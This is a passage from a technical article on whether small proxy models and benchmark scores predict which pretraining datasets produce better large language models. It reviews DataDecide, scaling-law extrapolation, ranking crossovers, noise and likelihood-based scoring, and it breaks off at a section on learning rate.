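The shared factor is useful for some purposes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to predict how stronger models will do on difficult tasks. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to training compute within one model family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2. A family usually has only three to five models, and pooling families by compute works badly because they differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

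Ruan and colleagues get around this by measuring capability from benchmarks. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and reduced them to three principal components. The first alone explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together about 97%. The method then relies on two relationships:

capabilities ≈ *θ* × log(compute) + *ν*, with separate values of *θ* and *ν* for each family

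accuracy on the difficult task ≈ *σ*(*β* · capabilities + *α*), with the same *β* and *α* for every family

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The second relationship is the same for every family, so a researcher can fit it to all the models at once, including those whose compute is secret.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable from small models, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, the typical (root mean squared) error on the stronger models was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 points for predictions from training compute. The method also closely predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents from those of weaker models, although each test held out only the top one or two models. The researchers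 published further predictions in advance, which extrapolated well to models released over the following months.

Kearns objects that principal components don't account for measurement error, so the quirks of particular benchmarks end up in the estimates of capability. He also thinks it is a mistake to call the first component a capability, because it mostly reflects model size.

He compared his own model, which allows for error and includes size, with the principal-component method. He held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and used both methods to predict the top fifth of its scores. His model had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.47 (in squared units of the transformed scores), and did better on 12 tasks. But the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

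The second objection matters only to someone who wants to know what the component means. Ruan and colleagues intend it as a substitute for scale, so its close relationship with size is not a problem for their purpose. On Kearns's own data, both methods did much better than predicting from parameter count alone, which had an average error of 3.56. But neither comparison shows that researchers can use the method to choose between two training datasets at a fixed model size, and Ruan and colleagues say that their laws don't apply directly to pretraining decisions.

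### When adjustment is a mistake

Whether to adjust for scale depends on the decision. The pooled correlation is the relevant one for choosing among models of all sizes. In the worked example, a customer choosing from the wide group would get 80% of pairs right, and the partial correlation of zero would wrongly suggest that the proxy is worthless. The proxy adds nothing for a customer who already knows each model's scale, but it is useful when developers keep scale secret, because scores on it reveal scale.

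Adjusting for date can also remove real progress that matters to the user. As Zhu points out, the date trend contains such progress because newer models benefit from better data and training methods. A company deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model should count that progress, but it can't help a company choose among this month's releases, so that company should look at correlations among models released at about the same time.

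Range restriction can also make a useful proxy look weak. A developer might use a proxy to discard the weakest 90 of 100 candidates, then find that it barely correlates with the outcome among the remaining ten, even though it may have been excellent for the first cut.

### A procedure for checking a proxy

The simplest check is to plot outcome against proxy, with points coloured by model size band. If outcome rises with the proxy from band to band but shows no trend within each band, the proxy is probably measuring only scale. If outcome also rises within each band, the proxy carries information beyond scale. Each band should cover about the same range of sizes as the models in the real decision. When sizes are unknown, release periods can define the bands.

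Narrow bands of model size or release date contain few models. Krakauer divided his data into four periods, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 in one period, which had eight models, and 0.43 in the latest, which had four. With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The next step is to adjust for size or release date using all the models at once. The researcher fits one curve that predicts the proxy score from size or date and another that predicts the downstream outcome, subtracts each prediction from the observed value, and correlates the residuals. A straight line often fits poorly because scores level off near the top and bottom, and a poor fit leaves some of the effect of scale in the residuals. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole model families, as Desai and colleagues do.

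The last step is to compare the proxy's predictions with a baseline that uses only size or release date. The researcher fits one statistical model that predicts the outcome from size and another that uses both size and the proxy, then tests both on model families excluded from the fitting. In the worked example, size alone gives a mean squared error of 1. Adding the useless proxy doesn't change the error, while adding the proxy that shares a skill with the outcome cuts it to 0.75. Testing the good proxy without size would hide most of this improvement, because its error alone is 0.95, only slightly lower than that of size alone.

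## Testing whether small models predict the ranking of large ones

Researchers have to adjust for size when they work with models that other people trained. If they can afford to train their own, they can keep everything except the data the same and see directly whether small models rank the datasets in the same order as large ones do. The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose the options, such as 25 datasets, and a target size, which is the largest the budget allows.
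2. Choose several smaller sizes, and a rule that sets the number of training tokens, the batch size and the learning rate at each size.
3. Train a model on every dataset at every size. At the target size, repeat each run from different random starting points (seeds).
4. Average each dataset's target scores over the repeated runs, and rank the datasets by these averages.
5. Rank the datasets at each smaller size, and calculate how often that ranking agrees with the target ranking and what share of the target's training compute it cost.

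The repeated runs are necessary because the target ranking is uncertain. Magnusson and colleagues found that on most tasks, the accuracy of billion-parameter models trained on the same data could vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. At that level of noise, the difference between two datasets has a standard error of about 1.6 points even after averaging three runs each. If two datasets are only a point apart, the experiment can't establish which is better, so a small model's ranking of them can't fairly be counted as wrong.

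### DataDecide's results by task

The 25 datasets in DataDecide include well-known collections of web text and many close variants. For example, one collection appears with and without code, another appears with stricter and looser quality filters, and three datasets mix the same two collections in different proportions. Developers often have to choose between variants like these. The 14 model sizes range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and the project took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors.

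The 80% decision accuracy at 150 million parameters is for the average score on all ten tasks, and it means about 60 of the 300 dataset pairs were put in the wrong order. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. A larger model stopped partway through training predicted the ranking as well as a smaller, fully trained model that had used the same compute.

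The average conceals large differences between tasks. ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, gave good predictions with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, which is roughly the cost of training the smallest model. MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, was also cheap to predict. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, needed much more compute. Its decision accuracy stayed flat among the smallest models and began to rise only above a certain amount of compute. BoolQ became informative only when the "small" models were partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models, which defeats the purpose of a proxy. (Noise explains some of these differences, as does how far apart a task places the datasets.)

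A developer therefore can't assume that the 80% figure applies to the task they care about. They need the decision accuracy for that task, at the proxy size they plan to use.

### Extrapolating from several sizes

Ranking datasets at one small model size can't predict a crossover, where one dataset overtakes another as models grow. Suppose models trained on dataset A score 40, 43 and 46 at three successive sizes, and those trained on dataset B score 34, 39 and 44. A is ahead at all three sizes, but if both trends continue, B will tie with A at the next size and score higher at the one after.

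Scaling laws are meant to capture such trends. Magnusson and colleagues used a two-step method, fitted separately for each dataset:

*L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^*α* + *E*

Acc(*L*) = *a* / [1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))] + *b*

The first equation predicts the task loss *L* from training compute *C*. The loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the benchmark's correct answers, and it falls towards a floor, *E*, as compute grows. The second equation converts the loss into accuracy along an S-shaped curve, where *b* sets the curve's lower end, *a* its height, *L*₀ its midpoint and *k* its steepness. If *a* is positive, *k* must be negative for accuracy to rise as loss falls. The researchers fitted the first equation to fully trained models and the second to both fully and partly trained models. They then extrapolated each dataset's curves to a billion parameters and chose the dataset with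 the highest predicted accuracy.

DataDecide tested eight versions of this scaling-law method. One dropped the floor *E*, for instance, and another predicted accuracy directly from compute. None led to better decisions than ranking models at a single size with the same compute. Even when fitted to every size below the target, the standard version missed the actual accuracy by 3.1 points on average. The worst version, which had separate terms for model size and training tokens, missed by 65 points. Every DataDecide model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so size and tokens rose together and the fit could barely separate their effects.

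Extrapolation fits a separate curve to each dataset, and errors in those fits can change the ranking. It also requires training models at several sizes, so it is worthwhile only if it catches enough real crossovers. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the success of single-size rankings that crossovers are fairly uncommon, but they also report that the observed trends cross frequently and that real crossovers are difficult to distinguish from noise.

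Poorly tuned small models could be another reason the extrapolations did no better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on larger models. They couldn't fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but the law was accurate with 256. Small models were also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

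DataDecide used a rule of thumb to set one combination of settings per model size, so its curves may partly reflect how well that rule suited each size. This is uncertain because Lourie and colleagues studied model design choices with the data held fixed, and they expect dataset comparisons to need different techniques. They also found that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the models are well tuned.

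### How a model that is guessing can still predict

A small model may be useful as a proxy even if it can't do the task. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of various sizes on ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. They correlated the small models' losses with those of models with 760 million parameters. The correlations were generally high, even for models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute. On HellaSwag and on COPA, which tests reasoning about cause and effect, some small models were no more accurate than random guessing, but their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models.

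This is possible because accuracy depends on whether the right answer is more probable than the wrong ones, while the loss here depends on how probable the text is. In a simplified example, a small model trained on dataset A gives every token of every possible HellaSwag ending a probability of 0.10, and one trained on dataset B gives every token 0.05. Neither model favors the right ending over the wrong ones, so both score 25%. But their losses are 2.30 and 3.00, perhaps because A contains more descriptions of everyday events. A large model trained on A would probably also predict such text better than one trained on B, so the two sizes would rank the datasets in the same order.

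The example also shows a limitation of the finding. Khaddaj and colleagues predicted the large model's loss, and a dataset can lower the loss by making right and wrong endings equally more probable. To choose data for accuracy, a developer also needs evidence that lower loss in the small model goes with higher accuracy in the large one.

The ten datasets were also easier to tell apart than many real candidates. Six came from separate sources, such as Wikipedia, and the other four were selected for various target tasks. These differences spread the losses widely, which tends to raise correlations. Even so, the correlations were weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the large ones.

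Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training data. They used a proxy to estimate how much each training example would help on a given test, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the data it rated most helpful. The selected data always beat a random selection, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, whereas losses still correlated well at a 175-fold gap. Picking individual training examples is harder than ranking ten datasets, so a high correlation for the ranking doesn't validate the proxy for picking examples.

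### Rankings that reverse

Some crossovers are too large to be noise. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine datasets, using 300 billion tokens for each model. The ranking of the conventional web datasets was broadly stable across sizes. But MixtureVitae, which contains unusually large amounts of mathematics, code and instructions, ranked near the bottom at the smallest size. At the largest, it roughly matched FineWeb-Edu, a strong collection of educational web pages.

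Nearly all of that rise relative to FineWeb-Edu came from two of the eleven tasks. At 1.7 billion parameters, MixtureVitae scored 0.39 on MMLU against 0.26 for FineWeb-Edu, and 0.49 on CommonsenseQA against 0.21. On the other nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu still led by 0.64 to 0.59. The crossover therefore seems to reflect an ability to answer these two tests that appears only in the larger models. A developer with no interest in MMLU or CommonsenseQA would have been right to prefer FineWeb-Edu.

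Rankings can also reverse because good data runs out. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The models were trained on the same text many times. The raw text ranked last of the six datasets at low compute but first at high compute. With 15-million-parameter models, the raw text showed no sign of ever overtaking four of the filtered versions.

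This result is no reason for developers of today's models to abandon filters. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text might become better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, more than a billion times the compute of DataDecide's largest models. But the best filter strictness may change at much lower compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) covers more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Small models trained with 10²⁰ operations did best on the top 3% of the data. Extrapolating the trend gives the top 30% at 10²³ operations, but that is ten times the compute of the paper's largest runs.

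Even a small difference in model size can reverse a ranking when models train repeatedly on scarce data. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), 36 passes over a Wikipedia-based dataset gave a lower loss than 24 passes for models with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave the lower loss, by a clear margin of 0.139.

A shorter training run creates a similar problem, even if the model stays the same size. Suppose a developer plans to train on 10 billion tokens, a tenth of them from a collection of Wikipedia articles of only 117 million tokens. The model will go through the collection about 8.6 times in the full run, but through only about half of it in a trial one sixteenth as long. The collection will therefore look better in the trial than it will be in the full run.

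Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested shrinking the collection by the same factor as the run, so that the trial repeats it 8.6 times, as in the full run. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share of web text estimated from an ordinary trial of one sixteenth the length was off by 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Matching the repetition reduced the error to 0.10. For models with 30 million parameters, however, it raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55. Fitting a straight line to ordinary trials of two different lengths gave an error of 0.09 for the larger model, but used 19% of the full run's tokens. This extrapolation worked because the best mixture moved steadily in one direction as training grew longer.

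### The largest target sizes

DataDecide's target models are small by current standards. Its tasks are all multiple-choice because billion-parameter models can make measurable progress on them, and Magnusson and colleagues say that a larger target would require different tasks. The results therefore don't show whether small models predict, for example, which dataset will produce the better coding agent.

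Later work on ranking pretraining data has mostly used the same target size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reuses DataDecide's billion-parameter models. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix data sources, also uses a billion-parameter target. Its proxies with at least 15 million parameters had rank correlations of about 0.89 with the target, compared with 0.73 for proxies with one million.

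*DataComp-LM* (2024), which predates DataDecide, appears to have the largest target model in a direct comparison of pretraining rankings, at 7 billion parameters. It compared ten data curation methods and found a Pearson correlation of 0.838 between scores at 400 million and 7 billion parameters. With only ten methods, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.44 to 0.96. The correlation rose to 0.982 for proxies with 3 billion parameters, but training those took almost a fifth as much compute as training the target.

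Since DataDecide, researchers have checked rankings at 7 and 8 billion parameters for fine-tuning data, which takes much less compute to test. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, across seven selections of data. *HoneyBee* (2025) reports a strong correlation between image-reasoning models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

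| Source | Options ranked | Proxy size | Target size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 pretraining datasets | 150 million | 1 billion | About 80% of pairs |
| *Olmix* | Pretraining mixtures | 15 million or more | 1 billion | *ρ* ≈ 0.89 |
| *DataComp-LM* | 10 curation methods | 400 million | 7 billion | *r* = 0.838 |
| *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 7 fine-tuning selections | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | *ρ* = 0.82 |

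Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, predicted the scores of still larger models, with 13 and 32 billion parameters, from a billion-parameter model. Each data point was a different stage of training on the same dataset. Small and large models both improve as they train on more text, so their scores would rise together even if the small model were useless for comparing datasets. Koh and colleagues also tested whether a relationship fitted on one dataset held for a second one at 7 billion parameters. They stopped at one extra dataset because training the two models on it had already taken thousands of processor hours.

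Developers have to make decisions about models much larger than the ones they test. The small-scale experiments for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, went up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, using roughly 1,800 times the compute of the largest of those experiments. Its strong benchmark scores show that the chosen data was good, but only training a second model of that size on the rejected data could show whether that data would have been worse.

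A developer who can't afford that second model can still check whether the ranking changes across the sizes they can afford, as Nezhurina and colleagues recommend. This check would have revealed MixtureVitae's steady rise. But it would miss a reversal that begins above the largest size the developer trains, so they have to assume that none occurs.

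## Why the correlation changes with size and how better scoring restores it

Datasets can rank differently on small models than on large ones for several reasons. The benchmark may be too hard for the small models or too easy for the large ones. Scores may rise faster with model size for one dataset than for another. The scoring rule may also fail to capture most of what a small model has learned. Each cause has a recognisable sign and needs a different remedy.

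### Floors and ceilings

Two small models might have long-run accuracies of 25% and 26% on a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the better model scores higher only about 70% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 10,000 questions.

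Even a one-point gap is an optimistic assumption, because models that are mostly guessing have very similar scores. With a gap of 0.2 points, the order is right 54% of the time, even if large models trained on the same two datasets would differ by five points.

This floor effect is likely when nearly all the scores lie within two or three points of guessing and their order changes in a repeat run. If the order changes among scores well above guessing, the problem is ordinary noise, and averaging over more runs or questions will help. Tests without answer options have a floor at zero. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, Koh and colleagues found that a billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and trended in the wrong direction, while larger models improved steadily.

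A ceiling has a similar effect. Suppose one model's odds of answering correctly are 1.5 times another's. On a 1,000-question test of medium difficulty, they might score 60% and 50%, and the test would almost always rank them correctly. On an easy test of the same length, they might score 99.3% and 99.0%, and the ranking would be correct about 79% of the time.

Errors in the questions make matters worse, because a model can lose marks for a correct answer. Heineman and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects. A benchmark has hit its ceiling and needs harder questions when the best models cluster just below the maximum score and its correlation with the outcome is much lower among them than across the whole range of models.

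### Crossing curves

Better measurement doesn't remove a crossover between two datasets. Suppose models trained on dataset A score 30 + 2*k* and models trained on dataset B score 25 + 3*k*, where *k* counts tenfold increases in compute. The scores are equal at *k* = 5, and B leads above that. If the target is at *k* = 6, every comparison below *k* = 5 wrongly favors A, and more questions or repeat runs only make the developer more confident in the mistake.

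A gap that shrinks steadily as models grow, by more than repeat runs vary, suggests that the lines will cross. Detecting this trend requires precise scores. Suppose the developer measures both datasets at *k* = 0, 1 and 2, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. If the gap shrinks by 1 point per step, the standard error of that estimate is also 1 point, so the lines could easily be parallel. If each score instead has a standard error of a quarter of a point, the developer can tell that the lines converge, but the crossing could be anywhere from about *k* = 4 to *k* = 9. This uncertainty may partly explain why extrapolation did no better than ranking at a single size in DataDecide.

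Reversals like MixtureVitae's aren't surprising, since each dataset has its own scaling slope and loss floor, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out. The paper uses single-size experiments for quick comparisons and then fits scaling laws to check that the rankings hold across sizes.

### How wrong answers affect accuracy

A benchmark can also be unpredictable because of how the evaluator computes accuracy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues break the computation for a multiple-choice question into steps:

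1. Take the log of the probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Count the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The calculation first uses the wrong answers at step 3. In the following invented example, a larger model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one to both the right answer and the most probable wrong answer. The other options have negligible probability.

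| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the right answer | −4.61 | −3.91 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Probability of the tempting wrong answer | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Right answer's share | 56% | 40% |
| Counted as correct | Yes | No |

The larger model is better by the first two measures and worse by the last two. The loss on the right answer improves smoothly but does not reflect the wrong answer that decided the result.

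Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each step removes. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and for each question they correlated the score with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability. Step 2 leaves rank correlations unchanged because it preserves order. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the shares instead of picking the top answer. It did not restore the correlations, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

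Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a whole benchmark. If a model moves probability from one wrong answer to another, accuracy changes only if one of the two was close to overtaking the right answer, and nothing guarantees an opposite change on another question. Predicting accuracy would therefore require predicting each wrong answer's probability on each question. They found that these probabilities tend to rise along with the right answer's, which gives some hope of predicting them, but for a given probability of the right answer they can vary by several orders of magnitude.

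The probability of the right answer rises smoothly with model size, while accuracy changes erratically. But a score that correlates well with compute still has to be tested on whether it can predict which of two datasets will produce the better model.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks to see how often these problems prevent accurate prediction in practice. The tasks came from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models of many sizes on several datasets. They counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

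The result also depended on the text used to measure the loss. To compare models trained on different datasets, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same validation text, and the choice of text is somewhat arbitrary. When the validation text was C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and on a broader collection called RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was code, the C4 models appeared to do much better on HellaSwag at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better with web validation text and the C4 models looked better with code. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers a model's loss on code without making it better at answering questions.

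Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with DataDecide's on shared tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's. The two projects differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ scores showed no trend across the narrow range of losses in DataDecide's models, but did show one across the wider range in Gadre's.

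Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*

Here *C* is the training compute, *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark, and *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, its worst result. Methods that first predicted the loss and then converted it to accuracy had about three times the error of the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this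 to errors compounding between the steps.

Differences in method explain some of the apparent conflict between the two papers. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, which removes most of the floor effect. Their law is S-shaped, so it can fit some of the sudden rises that Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular. They also kept the data mixture fixed within each fit. When they trained on C4 alone, general question answering still scaled smoothly, but code and maths scores stayed near chance. The law therefore seems reliable for predicting the next size up with the same recipe, once models score clearly above chance, but this doesn't show that it is reliable for choosing between recipes.

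### Measuring signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues propose a cheap way to find out whether a benchmark can separate the candidates at a given size. It compares how far apart the models are with how much one model's score wobbles:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / their average

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

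The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar compute. The noise comes from a model's checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training, so measuring it requires no extra training. If 25 models score between 30 and 36 with a mean of 33, the signal is 6/33, or 0.18. If the checkpoints of a typical model have a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise is 0.5/33, or 0.015, and the ratio of signal to noise is 12.

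The researchers checked whether checkpoint noise is a fair substitute for kinds of noise that take more compute to measure. They trained 20 models with one billion parameters each, varying the random starting point in ten and the data order in the other ten. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from the starting point and 86% of the variation in noise from the data order.

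On the DataDecide models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated with it. Both matter because a benchmark can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, HellaSwag scores are steady but close together, while ARC Challenge scores are far apart but unsteady.

A high ratio can be misleading. One terrible dataset can raise the signal without making the others any easier to tell apart. And if the curves cross later, the benchmark is precisely measuring a ranking that won't hold.

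Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to improve the ratio, one of which was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though it discarded most of the questions. Many of the discarded subjects were probably poor tests, since half of the 20 subjects with frequent errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. A developer who selects subjects this way should confirm the gain on fresh datasets.

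The second change was to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the ranking at one billion parameters. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The third and most effective change was to replace accuracy with a measure of likelihood.

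### Scoring the likelihood of the answer

Magnusson and colleagues compared accuracy with several scores based on answer likelihood. These included the average probability of the right answer and the total probability of all the options. Two others penalised a model for favouring wrong answers, either by using the right answer's share of that total or by subtracting the probability of the most likely wrong answer. The researchers always ranked the large models by accuracy, so they were testing whether a small model's likelihoods could predict a large model's accuracy.

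For small models, the right answer's probability and the total probability of all the answer options were at least as good as any other score, and on five of the ten tasks they were better. The total also rewards probability on wrong answers, but these are usually on the same subject as the right one, so a model that gives every option a high probability was probably trained on more text about that subject. With likelihood scoring, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests were more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's compute, which is about what it takes to fully train a model with 10 million parameters.

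The advantage disappears near the target size. Once the proxy has more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the scores that penalise wrong answers tend to overtake the other two, whose decision accuracy sometimes falls. For a billion-parameter target, this happens when the proxy has roughly 320 million parameters. The analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests a reason. Leaving out the wrong answers removes a lot of noise, but the large model's accuracy depends on them. As the proxy approaches the target size, it probably distributes probability across the options more like the large model does, so ignoring the wrong answers discards more useful information.

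Scoring small models by likelihood helped on only some of the tasks that were too hard for them. On the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP, it raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. On two maths benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance, and it exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues ranked the large models by likelihood too.

Heineman and colleagues report larger gains from using bits per byte, the negative log probability of the right answer divided by its length in bytes. It improved decision accuracy on 90% of their benchmarks, including a rise from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH. But their formula applies the same score to small and large models, so switching to bits per byte also changes the large-model result being predicted. The Minerva MATH result therefore shows that small models can predict which dataset will make a large model give the right solutions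 more probability, not which will help it solve more problems.

### Scoring a worked solution

In reasoning tasks, a benchmark's official answer may be a bare number or an oddly formatted solution, unlike anything in a small model's training data. Koh and colleagues found that the likelihood a small model assigns to such text can be as noisy a measure as accuracy.

Their method, rBridge, has a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each question, and then measures how well the small model predicts that reasoning. Across five benchmarks, this lowered the small model's average loss by 74.7% compared with the official answers, so the text was much more familiar to it. Some parts of the reasoning, such as line breaks and numbering, have little to do with solving the problem. rBridge therefore gives each token a weight:

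token score = −log *p* × *w*

Here *p* is the small model's probability for the token, and *w* is the strong model's probability for it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The idea is that the strong model assigns its highest probabilities to the steps that matter.

In one of three tests of rBridge, Koh and colleagues used proxy models with fewer than 100 million parameters to rank the 25 DataDecide datasets by how accurate 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on them would be on ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. rBridge ordered 80.8% of pairs correctly and needed at least 100 times less compute than the other scores to reach the same decision accuracy. They did not fit the ranking to the large models' results, so it needed no held-out data.

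The second test, across 15 stages of a single training run, was fairly easy. They held out a fifth of the stages at a time and predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from a 1-billion-parameter model. The average error on six benchmarks was 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 when they predicted from the small model's accuracy. Scoring the reasoning text without weights gave an error of 1.5, so most of the gain came from using that text.

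The third, harder test applied the fitted relationship to a second dataset. At 7 billion parameters, the predictions were within 1.5 points on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the method predicted 54.3% and the actual score was 44.6%. The method still picked the better dataset on all five benchmarks, which is encouraging but weak evidence because there were only two datasets.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extends the approach from one likelihood score to 80 token-level metrics. The evaluator runs a candidate model on an expert's solution and records ten quantities at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the model was. Averaging each quantity with eight different token weightings, such as weighting by rarity, gives the 80 metrics. The evaluator needs only the solution's text from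 the expert, so the expert can be a person or a model whose probabilities aren't available.

The main experiment ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks. The table gives the average rank correlation with accuracy on benchmarks held out from the fitting.

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on generic web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
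| Best single token-level metric | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.78 |
| Weighted combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

rBridge's low correlation here is a warning about external validity. It worked well for small models that differed only in their data, but not for models that also differed in size, architecture and fine-tuning.

For the learned scores, each round of the test held out a different pair of the six benchmarks, covering all 15 possible pairs. It chose the metrics and weights using the other four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then computed the correlation on the held-out pair across all 18 models. The test that produced the 0.81 therefore used only new benchmarks, but a mix of new models and models already used for fitting. The same models tend to do well on every reasoning benchmark, so a method that had learned which of the 11 or so fitted models were strong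 could rank them fairly well on a new one. Adding simpler baselines, such as ranking the models by size or by their average accuracy on the four known benchmarks, would make the comparison more convincing.

The paper also applied the metrics to DataDecide. The best one, top-five accuracy with more weight on common tokens, ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. But the researchers picked the top-five metric after seeing how all 80 metrics performed on the same 25 datasets, so part of its lead may be luck.

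The researchers also used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. They chose a token-level metric for each benchmark using only the early checkpoints. Predictions from these metrics had a typical error of 2.4 points across ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for predictions from generic loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. On OpenBookQA, however, the token-level prediction was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exact.

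No single metric was best for all three tasks of ranking model families, choosing datasets and forecasting a training run. A developer therefore has to select a metric using outcomes from the kind of decision it will inform, then test it on models or datasets that weren't used to select it.

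## Repeating the test under other training conditions

A precise score can still give a ranking that holds for only one training recipe. For example, different datasets suit different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far training moves a model's parameters at each step. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and on a version with stricter limits on repetitive text. DCLM did better at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the ranking reversed at the slightly higher one.

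Developers rarely train a large model with exactly the same settings as the small ones, and they usually fine-tune it afterwards, so they need to know whether the correlation between small and large models holds after those changes.

### Learning rate

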